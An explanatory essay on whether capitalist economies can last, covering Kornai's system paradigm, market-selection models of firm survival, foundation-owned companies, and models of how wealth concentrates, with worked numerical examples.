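# Whether Profit-Based Economies Can Last, and What Would Replace Them

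## What a profit-based economy is, and what it means for one to last

In a profit-based economy, commonly called capitalism, private investors own most firms and invest where they expect a profit, and the firms hire people for wages. Economies of this kind, including ones as different as the United States and Germany, produce most of the world's output. People have argued for well over a century about whether such economies can last. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what changes an economy can go through and still count as the same one.

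### The parts, and how they come apart

A profit-based economy combines private ownership of productive assets, wage labour, market prices and investment for profit. A bakery can involve all four. An investor buys the ovens, hires bakers, sells bread at whatever price customers will pay, and opens a second shop if the first one makes money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) notes that each feature has existed on its own for a very long time, so scholars disagree about what makes the combination distinctive. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Capitalist institutions* emphasises the firm, in which owners pay employees, direct their work, own what the employees make and sell it for profit. Property and markets were important in many places long before firms of this kind did most of the production.

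Each part can change while others stay the same. Under market socialism, the public owns the ovens, but the bakery still buys flour and sells bread at market prices. In a worker cooperative, the bakers own the business, so no outside investor hires them. China's state-owned firms sell in markets, although the government is the main shareholder.

China's mix of state and private ownership is large enough to matter for any claim about the world economy. The Peterson Institute for International Economics (2026) put the private sector's share of the market value of China's 100 largest listed companies at 41 per cent by the middle of 2026. This line of research defines "private" strictly. Huang and Véron (2022), in *The Private Sector Advances in China*, count a company as private if the state holds less than 10 per cent of its equity, state-owned if the state holds more than half, and mixed if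 the stake is in between. On those definitions, the other 59 per cent of the value is in companies where the state holds at least 10 per cent. The figure leaves out unlisted and smaller businesses, so it does not measure the private share of the whole economy.

An economy can have price tags without having a price mechanism. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), a theoretical paper on why capitalism has persisted, defines the price mechanism as decentralised prices that form in exchange, clear markets, and constrain buyers and sellers who have to live within their budgets. Soviet shops had price lists and customers paid in roubles, but planners set the prices, which did not reflect what was scarce. Ova therefore classes the core of the Soviet economy as a system without prices. If a ministry tells a bakery how many loaves to bake and what to charge, the price mechanism no longer operates,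 regardless of who owns the bakery.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* calls an economy socialist if the bulk of its productive assets is under social, democratic control, even if the ownership rule is the only thing that has changed. It calls an economy statist if the state runs it and the people who work in it have no democratic control over the state. "The end of private ownership" could therefore mean at least two different systems, and someone who fears one may be hoping for the other.

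Scholars disagree about how freely the parts of an economic system can be recombined. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who spent much of his life under socialism, compared economic systems to a supermarket in which the customer is not allowed to choose. As Mihályi and Szelényi summarise it, each system comes as a whole, with good and bad features in fixed proportions. *The System Paradigm Revisited* (Kornai, 2016) lists three primary features of capitalism: dominant private ownership, dominant market coordination, and a ruling political group that upholds both. Six secondary features tend to follow, among them more job-seekers than jobs, fast technical progress, high income inequality, and the bankruptcy of most firms that keep losing money. Socialist countries tended towards the reverse: labour shortages, slow innovation, lower inequality, and soft budget constraints, meaning that firms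 expected the state to cover their losses.

Kornai treats these links as strong tendencies and leaves room for exceptions. Communist parties ruled all 47 socialist countries in his comparison, so it cannot separate the effects of public ownership from those of one-party rule. That makes it weak evidence about what publicly owned firms would do in a democracy with working markets. China is a different kind of test of these links, because it combines one-party rule with market prices and mixed ownership. Mihályi and Szelényi think China is hard enough to classify that they add eleven criteria to Kornai's nine for deciding which kind of system a country has.

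The word "most" is also vague. Kornai asks whether private ownership dominates at 70 per cent but not at 69, and declines to set a threshold. One would have been hard to apply anyway, because no national statistical office regularly publishes output by type of owner. Borderline countries will remain hard to classify, but the vagueness matters little for the large historical cases.

### How young it is

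According to CORE Econ, before about 1600 individuals and families did most of the world's producing, on farms and in workshops, and wage employment played a minor role. Production by firms spread in Britain from the seventeenth century, and elsewhere later. The profit-based economy became dominant across nearly the whole world only within the lifetimes of many people now working. Kornai calculates that socialist countries held 34.7 per cent of the world's population in the late 1980s. By 2016 the share was 0.3 per cent, all in North Korea, though this figure depends on no longer counting China as socialist. According to an LSE review, the economist Branko Milanovic argues in *Capitalism, Alone* (2019) that capitalism has for the first time become the world's only socio-economic system, except in a few countries.

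People have predicted the end of capitalism for nearly as long as it has had factories. Karl Marx expected wage-earners to overthrow it, the sociologist Max Weber thought a new prophet would eventually lead society beyond it, and the economist Joseph Schumpeter expected capitalist societies to lose respect for entrepreneurs and drift into bureaucratic socialism. By Ova's count, commentators have announced its terminal crisis at least fifteen times since 1848. Confidence that it will last has been just as common. Economists in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman hold that markets correct their own crises and go wrong when politicians interfere. Kornai remarks in passing that capitalism will probably exist for several more centuries, but gives no argument for that figure. Capitalism has been dominant almost everywhere for only a few decades, which is thin evidence for any forecast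 that long.

### Three questions about lasting

Claims that capitalism is "stable" or "doomed" usually run together three separate questions.

One test of whether a profit-based economy lasts is whether it recovers from crises, with output, employment and banking returning to working order after a crash, a war or a pandemic. Ova defines a crisis as a departure from normal functioning that ends in a return, and a collapse as a departure that does not. Collapse can take two forms. In disintegration, the old way of coordinating production fails and nothing that works takes its place. In replacement, something other than prices permanently takes over the coordination. The distinction is useful because a country can suffer disintegration without replacement, and people who predict a breakdown often assume that a successor will follow.

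One test of whether a profit-based economy has lasted is whether its core rules survive, since an economy can recover under new rules or under the old ones. After American output fell by roughly a quarter between 1929 and 1933, Congress created federal deposit insurance and a regulator for the stock market. Regulation grew considerably, but private investors still owned the firms and hired the workers, and all four parts of the profit-based economy remained.

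The hardest question by far is whether anything could still change those rules, because it concerns what would happen if people tried. Lock-in is the usual term for a state of affairs that, once reached, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Long survival doesn't prove lock-in. A rule may have lasted a century because most people were content with it, or because those who wanted it gone never had a chance to remove it. The historical record looks the same in both cases until somebody makes a serious attempt to change the rule.

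People often treat evidence on one of these questions as evidence on another. For example, Ova's central theorem concerns only the price mechanism. An economy made up entirely of cooperatives or publicly owned firms trading at market prices would count as persistence in that paper. Ova acknowledges this and suggests that readers think of the paper as "The Persistence of the Price Mechanism". Much would still have changed for shareholders and for employees who had just become part-owners.

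### Telling system change from reform

A system change is a lasting replacement, across most of an economy, of the rules on at least one of three things: who owns productive assets, how people get work, or how production is coordinated. Reform changes results within those rules, sometimes dramatically. "Lasting" is imprecise, but a workable definition is that the new rules outlive both the emergency that prompted them and the rulers who introduced them.

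The Nordic welfare state is the case people most often misclassify, and judging it requires a measure of inequality. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everybody has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. Suppose the poorer half of a country shares 20 per cent of the income equally and the richer half shares the other 80 per cent equally. The Gini is then 0.3, and the average gap between the incomes of two people picked at random is 60 per cent of the average income. In real countries incomes also vary within each half, but Denmark's Gini was similar, at 0.29 in 2024 according to Nordic Statistics. Norway's was 0.24 and the European Union's was 0.29.

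The 2019 income figures that Ova cites for three countries are almost the same before the state intervenes and very different afterwards.

| Country | Gini of market incomes | Gini after taxes and transfers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.512 | 0.273 | 0.239 |
| United Kingdom | 0.508 | 0.366 | 0.142 |
| United States | 0.505 | 0.395 | 0.110 |

The near-tie in the first column is partly due to pensions and employment patterns, as Ova concedes, so it doesn't show that Finnish and American labour markets are equally unequal. The second column is firmer evidence. Finland ends up with a far more even distribution of income while private investors still own most firms, people still find work by getting hired, and firms still sell at market prices. By the test, that is reform. Kornai's list leads to the same verdict, since it puts inequality among the secondary features. Generous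 benefits do weaken one of the rules, because a worker who can afford to refuse a bad job is under less pressure to sell labour at all. Benefits high enough to make wage work optional for most people would change how people obtain a living, but the Nordic countries have not gone that far.

Wartime planning comes closer to passing the test. During the Second World War the British government rationed food, directed workers into essential industries and allocated raw materials, so prices did much less to coordinate the economy. Yet Kornai classes Churchill's Britain as capitalist, and Hitler's Germany too. The British controls fail the test because they were temporary. The government had lifted rationing within about a decade of the war's end. Most private owners kept their firms throughout, but Britain would still have changed system if the controls had stayed in peacetime. The episode shows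 how quickly a rich country can suspend the price mechanism when its government and most of its people agree on a single overriding aim.

Soviet collectivisation meets every criterion. From 1929 the state forced peasants to merge their plots, animals and tools into collective farms, told the farms what to deliver, and set the prices it paid. Ownership, work and coordination all changed, and the new rules outlasted Stalin by almost four decades. Ova sets a stricter time requirement: a replacement for prices counts as permanent only if it lasts a century without disintegrating or bringing prices back. The Soviet core lasted 62 years, so it falls short. Ova admits that he chose the century already knowing the Soviet result, and that an observer in 1980 could reasonably have thought the theory was failing. A century is a defensible test of whether a change is permanent, but using it to decide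 whether a change happened at all would exclude one that governed several generations of working lives.

### Who gets the income, and who holds the power

The Gini measures how income is spread across people, while the capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. The capital share rises whenever output grows faster than labour income. In UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024), an official of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations' labour agency, describes a period in which labour income grew by 53 per cent and productivity by 58 per cent. If workers had begun with 60 of every 100 units of income, growth at those rates would leave them with about 92 of 158, or 58 per cent, and the capital share would have risen from 40 to 42 per cent. How much a rising capital share matters depends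 on who owns the capital. If every citizen owned an equal stake in every firm, the capital share could rise considerably without making incomes less equal.

Ownership also affects politics. De jure power is assigned by law, such as the vote, while de facto power comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*, by Acemoglu and Robinson, illustrates the difference with the American South. After the Civil War, freed slaves gained the vote, which was a large transfer of de jure power. But the old planter elite kept its economic resources, better education and ability to act together. It blocked proposals to give land to the freed slaves, and once the last Northern troops had left in 1877, it used literacy tests and poll taxes to strip them of the vote. The farm economy that followed slavery remained low-wage and repressive into the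 1940s.

### Two opposed worries

Two fears recur in the long argument over profit-based economies. One is that they destroy themselves, because the pursuit of profit weakens something it depends on, such as sound banks, customers with money to spend, or the consent of people who own very little. The other is that they become entrenched, because those who gain from the rules use their gains to protect the rules until no election or movement can correct them.

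An economy can be safe from revolution for reasons that are bad for most people in it. Ova argues that elites redistribute just enough income to prevent a revolution. If that is right, there is good reason not to expect one, but the majority gets only what it could have won by threatening one. An entrenched elite also doesn't guarantee that the economy will survive, because a group strong enough to block every reform can also block the repairs needed in the next crisis.

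## Whether competition keeps firms seeking profit

One reason to expect profit-based economies to last is that competition may force firms to seek profit. Suppose a bakery owner pays above the going wage, buys more expensive flour and accepts a lower return. If her rivals undercut her and she has to close, her choices don't change how the remaining bakeries behave. On this view, the profit motive persists whether or not anyone defends it, because competition removes the firms that lack it.

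### The selection argument

Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this argument in a 1953 essay. He argued that a business that happens to act as if it were maximising its returns will prosper and gain the resources to expand, while any other will tend to lose resources and survive only with continued outside funding. Friedman was defending economists' assumption that firms maximise profit, not making a forecast about capitalism. But if he was right, competition between firms preserves the profit motive, and attempts to change it one firm at a time will fail.

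Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made the weaker claim that firms with positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear, even if the survivors earn far less than the maximum possible profit. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing. On this account, the kind-hearted bakery would survive as long as it covers its costs and its actual rivals are no better overall.

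Alchian also thought that firms can survive without foresight. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might praise them for planning ahead. If someone moved the petrol stations to another road, different travellers would get through, even though nobody had changed course.

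Luck can also look like skill for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. We can therefore infer little about a firm's policy from its age unless we know how many similar firms started out.

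### How maximising profit can ruin a firm

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, examined Friedman's version mathematically and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate randomly, and the firm goes bankrupt if its reserves run out. They define profit as the expected value of all the firm's future payouts, discounted at the interest rate. They count payouts instead of earnings because a firm that maximised earnings would never pay anything out.

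A firm that maximises profit in this sense has to decide how much of its earnings to keep. Reserves protect it against a run of losses, but each extra pound in reserve is worth less than the one before. At some point another pound adds only one pound to the value of the firm, and beyond that it adds less. The best policy is to keep all earnings until reserves reach this ceiling, then pay out any excess.

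Because the firm's reserves never rise above a fixed ceiling, a run of losses can always bankrupt it. Each time reserves reach the ceiling, there is some chance that this will happen before they reach it again, and a firm that keeps taking this chance will eventually fail. Dutta and Radner prove that the maximising firm fails with probability one and that its expected lifetime is finite.

A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can escape this. If it earns *m* a year on average with variance *s*, pays out a constant *w* that is less than *m*, and starts with reserves *y*, its chance of never failing is

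1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

The chance is above zero because reserves tend to grow, and after enough good years no plausible run of losses could exhaust them.

A firm that earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million, loses money in about three years out of ten. With interest at 5 per cent, Dutta and Radner's formulas give a ceiling of about £8.4 million for this firm. When it has £4 million in reserve, keeping another pound adds about £1.60 to its value. Here is how three policies compare if the firm starts with £8.4 million.

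| Policy | Value today of expected payouts | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything above £8.4 million | £20.0 million | 0 |
| Pay out £0.9 million a year | £14.2 million | 34 per cent |
| Pay out £0.5 million a year | £9.4 million | 88 per cent |

The maximising firm is certain to fail eventually, and it lasts about 121 years on average. Its owner accepts this because, at 5 per cent interest, a pound due in 121 years is worth about a quarter of a penny today. An owner who discounts at ordinary interest rates therefore has almost no financial reason to care whether the firm exists a century from now.

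Investors will refuse to fund a firm that doesn't maximise profit only if they can earn more elsewhere. If the owner who pays out £0.5 million a year needs to raise £8.4 million, she offers investors about £1.12 in present value for each pound they put in, while the owner who maximises profit could offer £2.39. If the going rate is £1.10, both get funded. Only firms whose best possible return just equals the going rate have to maximise profit.

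Dutta and Radner describe a cautious entrepreneur who pays her investors the full market return but leaves her own share of the profits in the firm. She alone bears the cost of these extra reserves, which give the firm a chance of surviving forever.

This freedom depends on the best opportunities being scarce. If anybody could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors could always get the best return and would fund only firms that maximise profit. Friedman's argument would then hold. Dutta and Radner show that any delay in copying, however short, leaves room for other kinds of firm.

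Dutta and Radner find that although new profit-maximising firms keep replacing those that fail, the number operating at any time levels off. Firms that never fail keep accumulating, so after a long time almost none of the surviving firms maximise profit.

"A long time" here can mean more than a thousand years. Suppose that ten of the maximising firms above start up every year, along with one that pays out £0.5 million. The number of maximisers levels off at around 1,200. Permanent survivors of the second kind accumulate at 0.88 a year, so they take nearly 1,400 years to outnumber the maximisers. No real market keeps the same technology and rules for that long. Although the theorem is good evidence that maximising isn't necessary for survival, it is poor evidence about what most firms will be doing in 2200.

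Counting firms can also be misleading, because profit maximisers can be few but rich. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which survival-minded firms become the great majority while the few remaining maximisers hold most of the wealth. Takeovers are another complication, since a company that hoards cash is an obvious target for a buyer who would pay it out. Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of their model, but accept that the threat of one could limit hoarding unless takeovers are expensive. This is probably the model's most serious omission for listed companies.

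There is some evidence that people value survival for its own sake. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, had laboratory participants manage a fluctuating cash reserve. When the policy with the highest expected earnings also gave good odds of survival, participants moved decisively towards it. When profit and survival conflicted sharply, they kept hoarding more cash than was best for their earnings.

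### When maximisers do win

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, reached a result much closer to Friedman's. Their basic model has no random shocks, and because it has no outside investors, a firm can grow only by reinvesting its revenue. If two owners are equally patient and one consistently gets a better return, the other's share of all business capital shrinks towards zero. If both reinvest the same fraction of their revenue but one firm gets only 1 per cent less revenue each year from what it reinvests, it will shrink relative to its rival by about 63 per cent after a century and by more than 99 per cent after five centuries.

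Even here, some badly run firms can survive. A patient owner can make up for poor decisions by reinvesting more. The only producer of something people need can't disappear, however badly its owner runs it, because the price of its product would rise until the firm made a profit.

An economy in which only profit-maximisers survive can still work badly. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two firms mostly make different goods that people use together, such as nuts and bolts. If the nut-maker has too much capital, it makes too many nuts, the price of nuts collapses, and it loses money. The bolt-maker then has too much capital and makes too many bolts. When the goods are hard enough to substitute for each other, these swings never die out, and the economy never settles on the right mix.

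In another example, two efficient firms compete with two inefficient ones, and under some conditions only the inefficient pair survives. A newcomer with one of the better technologies fails even if it starts with a third of all the capital. Each of the four firms does the best it can with the money it has. The efficient pair could drive out the others by merging, because a single owner would divide the capital between them sensibly, while separate firms guided by last year's profits do not.

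Adding outside investors doesn't reliably help competition eliminate badly run firms. If every investor forecasts correctly, nobody funds such firms, so there are none to eliminate. If some investors forecast wrongly, they may still do well enough to keep funding them. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor whose forecasts would be right if everyone shared them has to start with more than 99.9 per cent of the wealth to end up with all of it. Blume and Easley chose the investment rule behind that figure to make their point, so the example shows only what can happen.

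The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Blume and Easley's firms face no random losses, so they don't need reserves and bad luck can't ruin them. They can also use any amount of extra capital on the same terms, so reinvesting makes them grow. In Dutta and Radner's model, extra capital eventually earns less than the rate of interest, so the maximiser pays it out.

They also use "maximise" differently. For Blume and Easley it means getting the most revenue from a given budget, while the owner's patience determines how much to reinvest. For Dutta and Radner it includes deciding how much to pay out, which is the decision that ruins the firm. Dutta and Radner accept that if profit meant earnings, competition between fully rational firms would favour those that maximised it. A bakery that wastes flour and one that hoards cash both fail to maximise profit, but wasting flour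 is a much greater disadvantage in competition.

### Companies that belong to foundations

Northern Europe has many companies that come close to Dutta and Radner's cautious firm. They belong to industrial foundations, which are non-profit bodies whose main purpose is to own a company and keep it going. Bosch and Rolex are two examples. A founder usually creates the foundation by giving it shares in the company, and cannot take them back. Nobody owns the foundation, so no one can press it for dividends to get rich.

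*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark with other Danish firms between 2003 and 2012. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, as the theory would predict. Their ratio of equity to assets was about 11 percentage points higher than that of firms similar in size, profitability and industry. They also seemed to last longer, with an estimated 30 per cent surviving past the age of 40, against 10 per cent of other firms.

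Much of that gap could be an illusion, as with Borel's coin-tossers. Founders often set up a foundation when the company is about 30 years old, so companies that failed young never could have become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also made a comparison using only firms that had reached 30. Among these, 30 per cent of the foundation-owned firms were gone by the age of 60, compared with 80 per cent of the others. This is better evidence, although founders may still choose foundations for companies that are already unusually solid. The figures also count takeovers as losses, and a foundation can refuse a takeover.

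After adjusting for size and performance, however, Thomsen and colleagues found no significant difference between foundation-owned and family firms in the rate at which they closed or were absorbed. Survival may depend on having a patient owner of any kind. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) discloses that Copenhagen Business School and nine industrial foundations funded the research.

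Other work suggests that foundation-owned companies can pursue aims besides profit and stay in business. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the research, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but depends on good governance. A comparison across 28 countries found that foundation-owned firms had higher environmental and social scores and competitive financial results, according to one of its authors in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*.

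Foundation-owned companies tend to grow more slowly than investor-owned ones. A foundation that won't give up control can't raise much money by selling shares, so it must pay for expansion mostly out of earnings. Nearly all of these companies also began as ordinary private businesses. They are good evidence that a large firm can stop working for private investors and survive, but not that an economy made up of such firms would create enough new companies.

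### From firms to a whole economy

The most reliable effect of competition is to make firms cover their costs. This would apply just as much to a worker cooperative or a publicly owned bakery selling at market prices, so it gives no reason to think that private investors must own the firms. If investor-owned firms continue to dominate, it may be because they are easier to start and can raise money more quickly, rather than because other kinds of firm fail.

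Even the need to cover costs depends on rules that firms don't control. Firms in the socialist economies had soft budget constraints, meaning that they could survive losses because the state often covered them. A government that changes its bankruptcy law, taxes or subsidies also changes which firms survive, and competition between firms can't stop it from doing so.

The argument that competition selects for profit-seeking firms cannot simply be extended to whole economies. Selection works among firms because there are many of them, new ones start every year, and unsuccessful ones close. But there are only about two hundred countries, they copy one another, and a country that does badly for decades usually survives. Whether its government keeps or replaces the old economic rules depends largely on who holds power.

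## How wealth concentrates, and how far it has

Wealth is one of the main sources of de facto power, so the risk of entrenchment depends partly on how much of a country's wealth a few people hold. At least four processes concentrate wealth: compounding, luck, higher returns on larger fortunes, and differences in patience. One family can benefit from all four at once, but they have different causes, so a measure that stops one may not affect the others.

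### Compounding

The French economist Thomas Piketty made compounding central to the modern debate in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He compared *r*, the average yearly return on wealth, with *g*, the yearly growth of the economy. If *r* is greater than *g*, the owner of a fortune can live off part of the return, reinvest the rest, and still grow richer faster than people who live on wages.

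If a fortune earns 5 per cent a year and its owner spends a fifth of the earnings, it grows by 4 per cent a year. The fortune doubles relative to the economy in about 36 years if the economy grows by 2 per cent a year.

An owner's wealth grows faster than the economy only if the rate of return, *r*, exceeds the economy's growth rate, *g*, by more than the percentage of that wealth the owner spends each year. If *r* is 5 per cent and *g* is 2 per cent, an owner who spends three-fifths of the return only keeps pace with the economy, and one who spends more falls behind.

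Taxes slow the process too. If the government takes 30 per cent of the return and the owner spends a fifth of what is left, the fortune grows by 2.8 per cent a year and needs about 89 years to double relative to the economy. Division among heirs can stop the process. Without the tax, the fortune grows by 79 per cent relative to the economy over a 30-year generation. If two children then split it, each starts with about 10 per cent less, relative to the economy, than the parent did. Rich families have long had ways to avoid this, such as leaving everything to the eldest child or marrying into another fortune.

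Compounding can lead to a high but stable level of inequality because some families lose their money in every generation. Blanchet (2022), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, notes that most economic models of wealth share one structure, in which a person's wealth next period is *a* × *w* + *b*. Here *w* is current wealth, *a* is a random multiplier that mostly reflects investment returns, and *b* is a smaller amount that usually comes from wages. Under general conditions, wealth in these models settles into a fixed distribution with a few very large fortunes at the top.

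A simple model shows how much the concentration of wealth depends on how fast fortunes grow. Every family has one heir per generation and saves the same modest sum from wages, and that sum grows with the economy. In each generation, half of the families, chosen at random, lose everything they inherited. The other half let it compound for 30 years at the untaxed rate above. The share of all wealth owned by the richest 1 per cent eventually settles at about 54 per cent, or about 10 per cent with the 30 per cent tax. The tax lowers the yearly growth of a fortune by only 1.2 percentage points, but the richest families are those that have avoided a loss for seven generations or more, so the difference has compounded for two centuries.

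A group's share of wealth cannot keep doubling indefinitely. A group that owned 6 per cent of the world's wealth and doubled its share every 36 years would own everything in about 145 years. Long before then, it would own so much of the world's capital that its rate of return would probably fall. How far it fell would depend on how easily capital can replace labour, which many of Piketty's critics have focused on. Piketty estimated that *r*, after taxes and capital losses, was below *g* for much of the twentieth century. He expected it to exceed *g* again in the twenty-first, mainly because growth would slow.

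### Luck

Wealth can also concentrate when nobody has an advantage. In the yard-sale model, two people meet and toss a fair coin for a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth. If both start with 100 and the fraction is 20 per cent, the first toss leaves the winner with 120 and the loser with 80. The next stake is 20 per cent of 80, which is 16. If the first loser wins this time, the first winner still has 104 to the other's 96, although each has won once.

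The poorer player loses ground because a 20 per cent loss and a 20 per cent gain, in either order, leave her with 96 per cent of what she had. After fifty wins and fifty losses she would have about 13 per cent, if she stayed the poorer player throughout. Each toss is still fair because her expected wealth doesn't change, as a small chance of becoming very rich balances a large chance of becoming poor.

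*Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) interprets the tosses as everyday trades in which one side misjudges what something is worth. The sum at stake is always a smaller fraction of the richer person's wealth, so she can survive a longer run of losses. In earlier work, Boghosian and two co-authors had proved that in a large population the Gini coefficient keeps rising towards 1, and in the end one person owns everything.

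That result depends heavily on the stake being a fraction of the poorer person's wealth. If each loser gave up a fraction of their own wealth, the rich would risk more than the poor on every toss, and inequality would level off well short of total concentration.

Redistribution also prevents this concentration of wealth. Boghosian and colleagues add a flat tax on wealth to the model and share the revenue equally. If average wealth is 100 and the tax is 2 per cent, a person with 1,000 pays 20 and gets 2 back, while a person with 10 pays 0.2 and also gets 2. With any steady flat tax, the distribution stabilises, and a higher rate makes it more equal.

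*Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (Greenberg and Gao, 2023) reports a proof by Bouleau and Chorro that income taxes alone do not stop one person from ending up with everything in models like this one. A likely reason is that stakes shrink as most people become poor, so a tax on winnings raises less and less. A tax on wealth, by contrast, still raises money from a rich person who has stopped trading.

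It is hard to say how much real inequality comes from this kind of luck. In *The Affine Wealth Model*, Li, Boghosian and Li (2016) extended the yard-sale model to allow for debt, since about 11 per cent of Americans owed more than they owned in 2016. Their model fitted 27 years of American survey data with an average error of less than 0.16 per cent. This is impressive, but they chose new parameter values as the data changed and assumed that the distribution had always had time to settle. Models with very different rules can also produce similar curves.

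Greenberg and Gao make the broader criticism that most of these models have no production, firms or wages, so they can show that chance could create great inequality but not that it did. One exception is a 2005 model by Ian Wright, in which people hire, work and spend at random. Everyone starts with the same amount of money and no employer. The population soon divides into employers, employees and unemployed people, and employers hold the largest fortunes.

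Most models also let anyone trade with anyone. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) describes a result by Börgers and Greengard for people who trade only with their neighbours in a network. In many such networks, wealth ends up with several people, no two of them neighbours, instead of with one person. For example, two shopkeepers who never trade with each other could each end up with all the money in their own village. If real economies work this way, cheaper transport and online trade may have let luck concentrate wealth on a larger scale.

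### Higher returns on larger fortunes

In the examples so far, the rich earned the same return as everybody else, or tossed the same fair coin. In practice they often earn higher returns. Piketty's best-known example comes from American universities, which publish the returns on their endowments. Between 1980 and 2010, endowments of less than $100 million earned about 6.2 per cent a year after inflation, while those of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10.2 per cent. If nothing were spent, 30 years at those rates would multiply a small fund by about 6 and a large one by about 18.

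Large investors have an advantage because good investment advice has a fixed cost. Piketty reported that Harvard spent about $100 million a year managing its endowment, which was about 0.3 per cent of its value. The same sum would use up a small endowment in a year. Rich investors can also buy into private companies that don't accept small stakes, and they usually borrow more cheaply.

Blanchet cites evidence that wealthier households earn higher returns. It comes from Sweden and Norway, where researchers could use unusually detailed records of what people own. This alone doesn't prove that the size of a fortune raises its returns, because people who are good at investing become rich, and rich people can take more risk. Bach, Calvet and Sodini, who studied the Swedish data, attributed most of the difference to risk. If they are right, wealthier households do earn more on average, but a long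 fall in share prices would reverse some of that advantage.

Boghosian and colleagues show what happens when this advantage competes with redistribution. They bias the yard-sale coin towards the richer player, by an amount proportional to the gap in wealth. Call the strength of this bias *ζ* and the rate of the wealth tax *χ*. As long as *ζ* is smaller than *χ*, there is no oligarch. Once it is larger, a vanishingly small group owns a share of all wealth equal to

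1 − *χ*/*ζ*.

If the bias is a quarter stronger than the tax, the oligarchs own 20 per cent of all wealth, and if it is twice as strong, they own half. Everybody else's wealth still follows an ordinary distribution. In an earlier model by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer player has a fixed edge, however small the gap in wealth, and one person's share jumps to 100 per cent once that edge is large enough. Both models have a threshold, so that result looks fairly robust, but how wealth is distributed beyond the threshold depends on details that nobody has measured well.

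Several things limit the advantage in real economies. A very large fund eventually runs out of excellent investments, much as extra capital earns less and less in Dutta and Radner's model of the firm. Cheap index funds give a saver with £1,000 nearly the same return on listed shares as a billionaire. Many of the largest fortunes consist of shares in one company, and their high returns last only until new firms take its customers.

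### Patience

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested that differences in patience could be enough to leave the most patient people with all the capital, living in comfort, while everyone else had only the bare minimum. In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of this conjecture, in which the less patient households own no capital and live on their wages.

Economists measure impatience by a discount rate. A household with a discount rate of 4 per cent wants to save when it can earn more than 4 per cent, and to spend its savings when it can earn less. If three households have discount rates of 3, 4 and 5 per cent, and capital earns 6 per cent, all of them save at first. As capital becomes more plentiful, its return falls. Below 5 per cent, the least patient household starts spending its savings, and below 4 per cent the middle one does too. The return stops falling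 at 3 per cent, where the most patient household is content to hold what it has. By then the other two have spent all their savings. Becker assumed that they could not borrow against future wages, or they would also have gone into debt.

Becker's proof describes the economy's final steady state, which could take a very long time to reach. Under a standard assumption about how people value consumption, a household whose discount rate is one percentage point above the return on capital cuts its spending by about 1 per cent a year, so its spending halves in about 70 years. The proof also treats each household as immortal, which means every heir would have to be as patient as the founder. In real families, a single extravagant heir can spend what several generations saved.

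Uncertainty about the future also keeps the result from holding exactly. People who might lose their jobs keep some savings even if they are impatient, so they don't end up with nothing. Blanchet points out that this motive for saving fades quickly as people get richer, so it can explain small savings but not large fortunes.

A progressive tax can stop wealth from concentrating further. Pierre-Daniel Sarte showed in 1997 that when tax rates rise with income, households with different levels of patience can all keep owning capital. Suppose capital earns 5 per cent before tax. A patient household with a discount rate of 3 per cent stops accumulating when its top tax rate reaches 40 per cent, because its after-tax return is then 3 per cent. A less patient household with a discount rate of 4 per cent stops when its top rate reaches 20 per cent. The patient household is still richer, but the gap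 between them stops growing.

Some evidence suggests that patience also matters in practice. Epper and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, measured the patience of more than 3,000 Danes in an experiment and compared the results with official records of their wealth. The more patient people ranked higher in the wealth distribution year after year. But patience was only one of many influences, and its role was far smaller than in Becker's extreme case.

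Institutions could come closer than families, because they needn't die or have heirs. An industrial foundation that reinvests nearly all its profits is about as patient as an owner can be. Laws already limit some such owners, for example by generally requiring American private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their investment assets every year. In Denmark, slow growth has kept foundation-owned companies from buying up the rest of the economy.

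### What drove the rise in the United States

The share of American wealth held by the richest 1 per cent has risen by more than 10 percentage points since the late 1970s, according to estimates by Saez and Zucman that Blanchet uses. The cause is hard to identify because most wealth data record how much the top 1 per cent owned in, say, 1980 and 2010 without following the same people between those years.

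Blanchet used the snapshots to estimate average saving and mobility (how much people move up and down the distribution) separately, by tracking how the distribution's shape changed from 1962 onwards. Higher average saving by the rich shifts the whole upper part of the distribution upwards, whereas high mobility flattens it, especially where it was steep to begin with. His estimate of mobility roughly matches what he found in surveys that followed the same households, and in the *Forbes* lists of the 400 richest Americans.

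In his results, higher saving at the top contributed most to the rise since the 1980s. Higher returns came second, mainly because assets such as shares rose in price, and greater inequality in pay came third. Changes in inheritance and marriage patterns contributed little.

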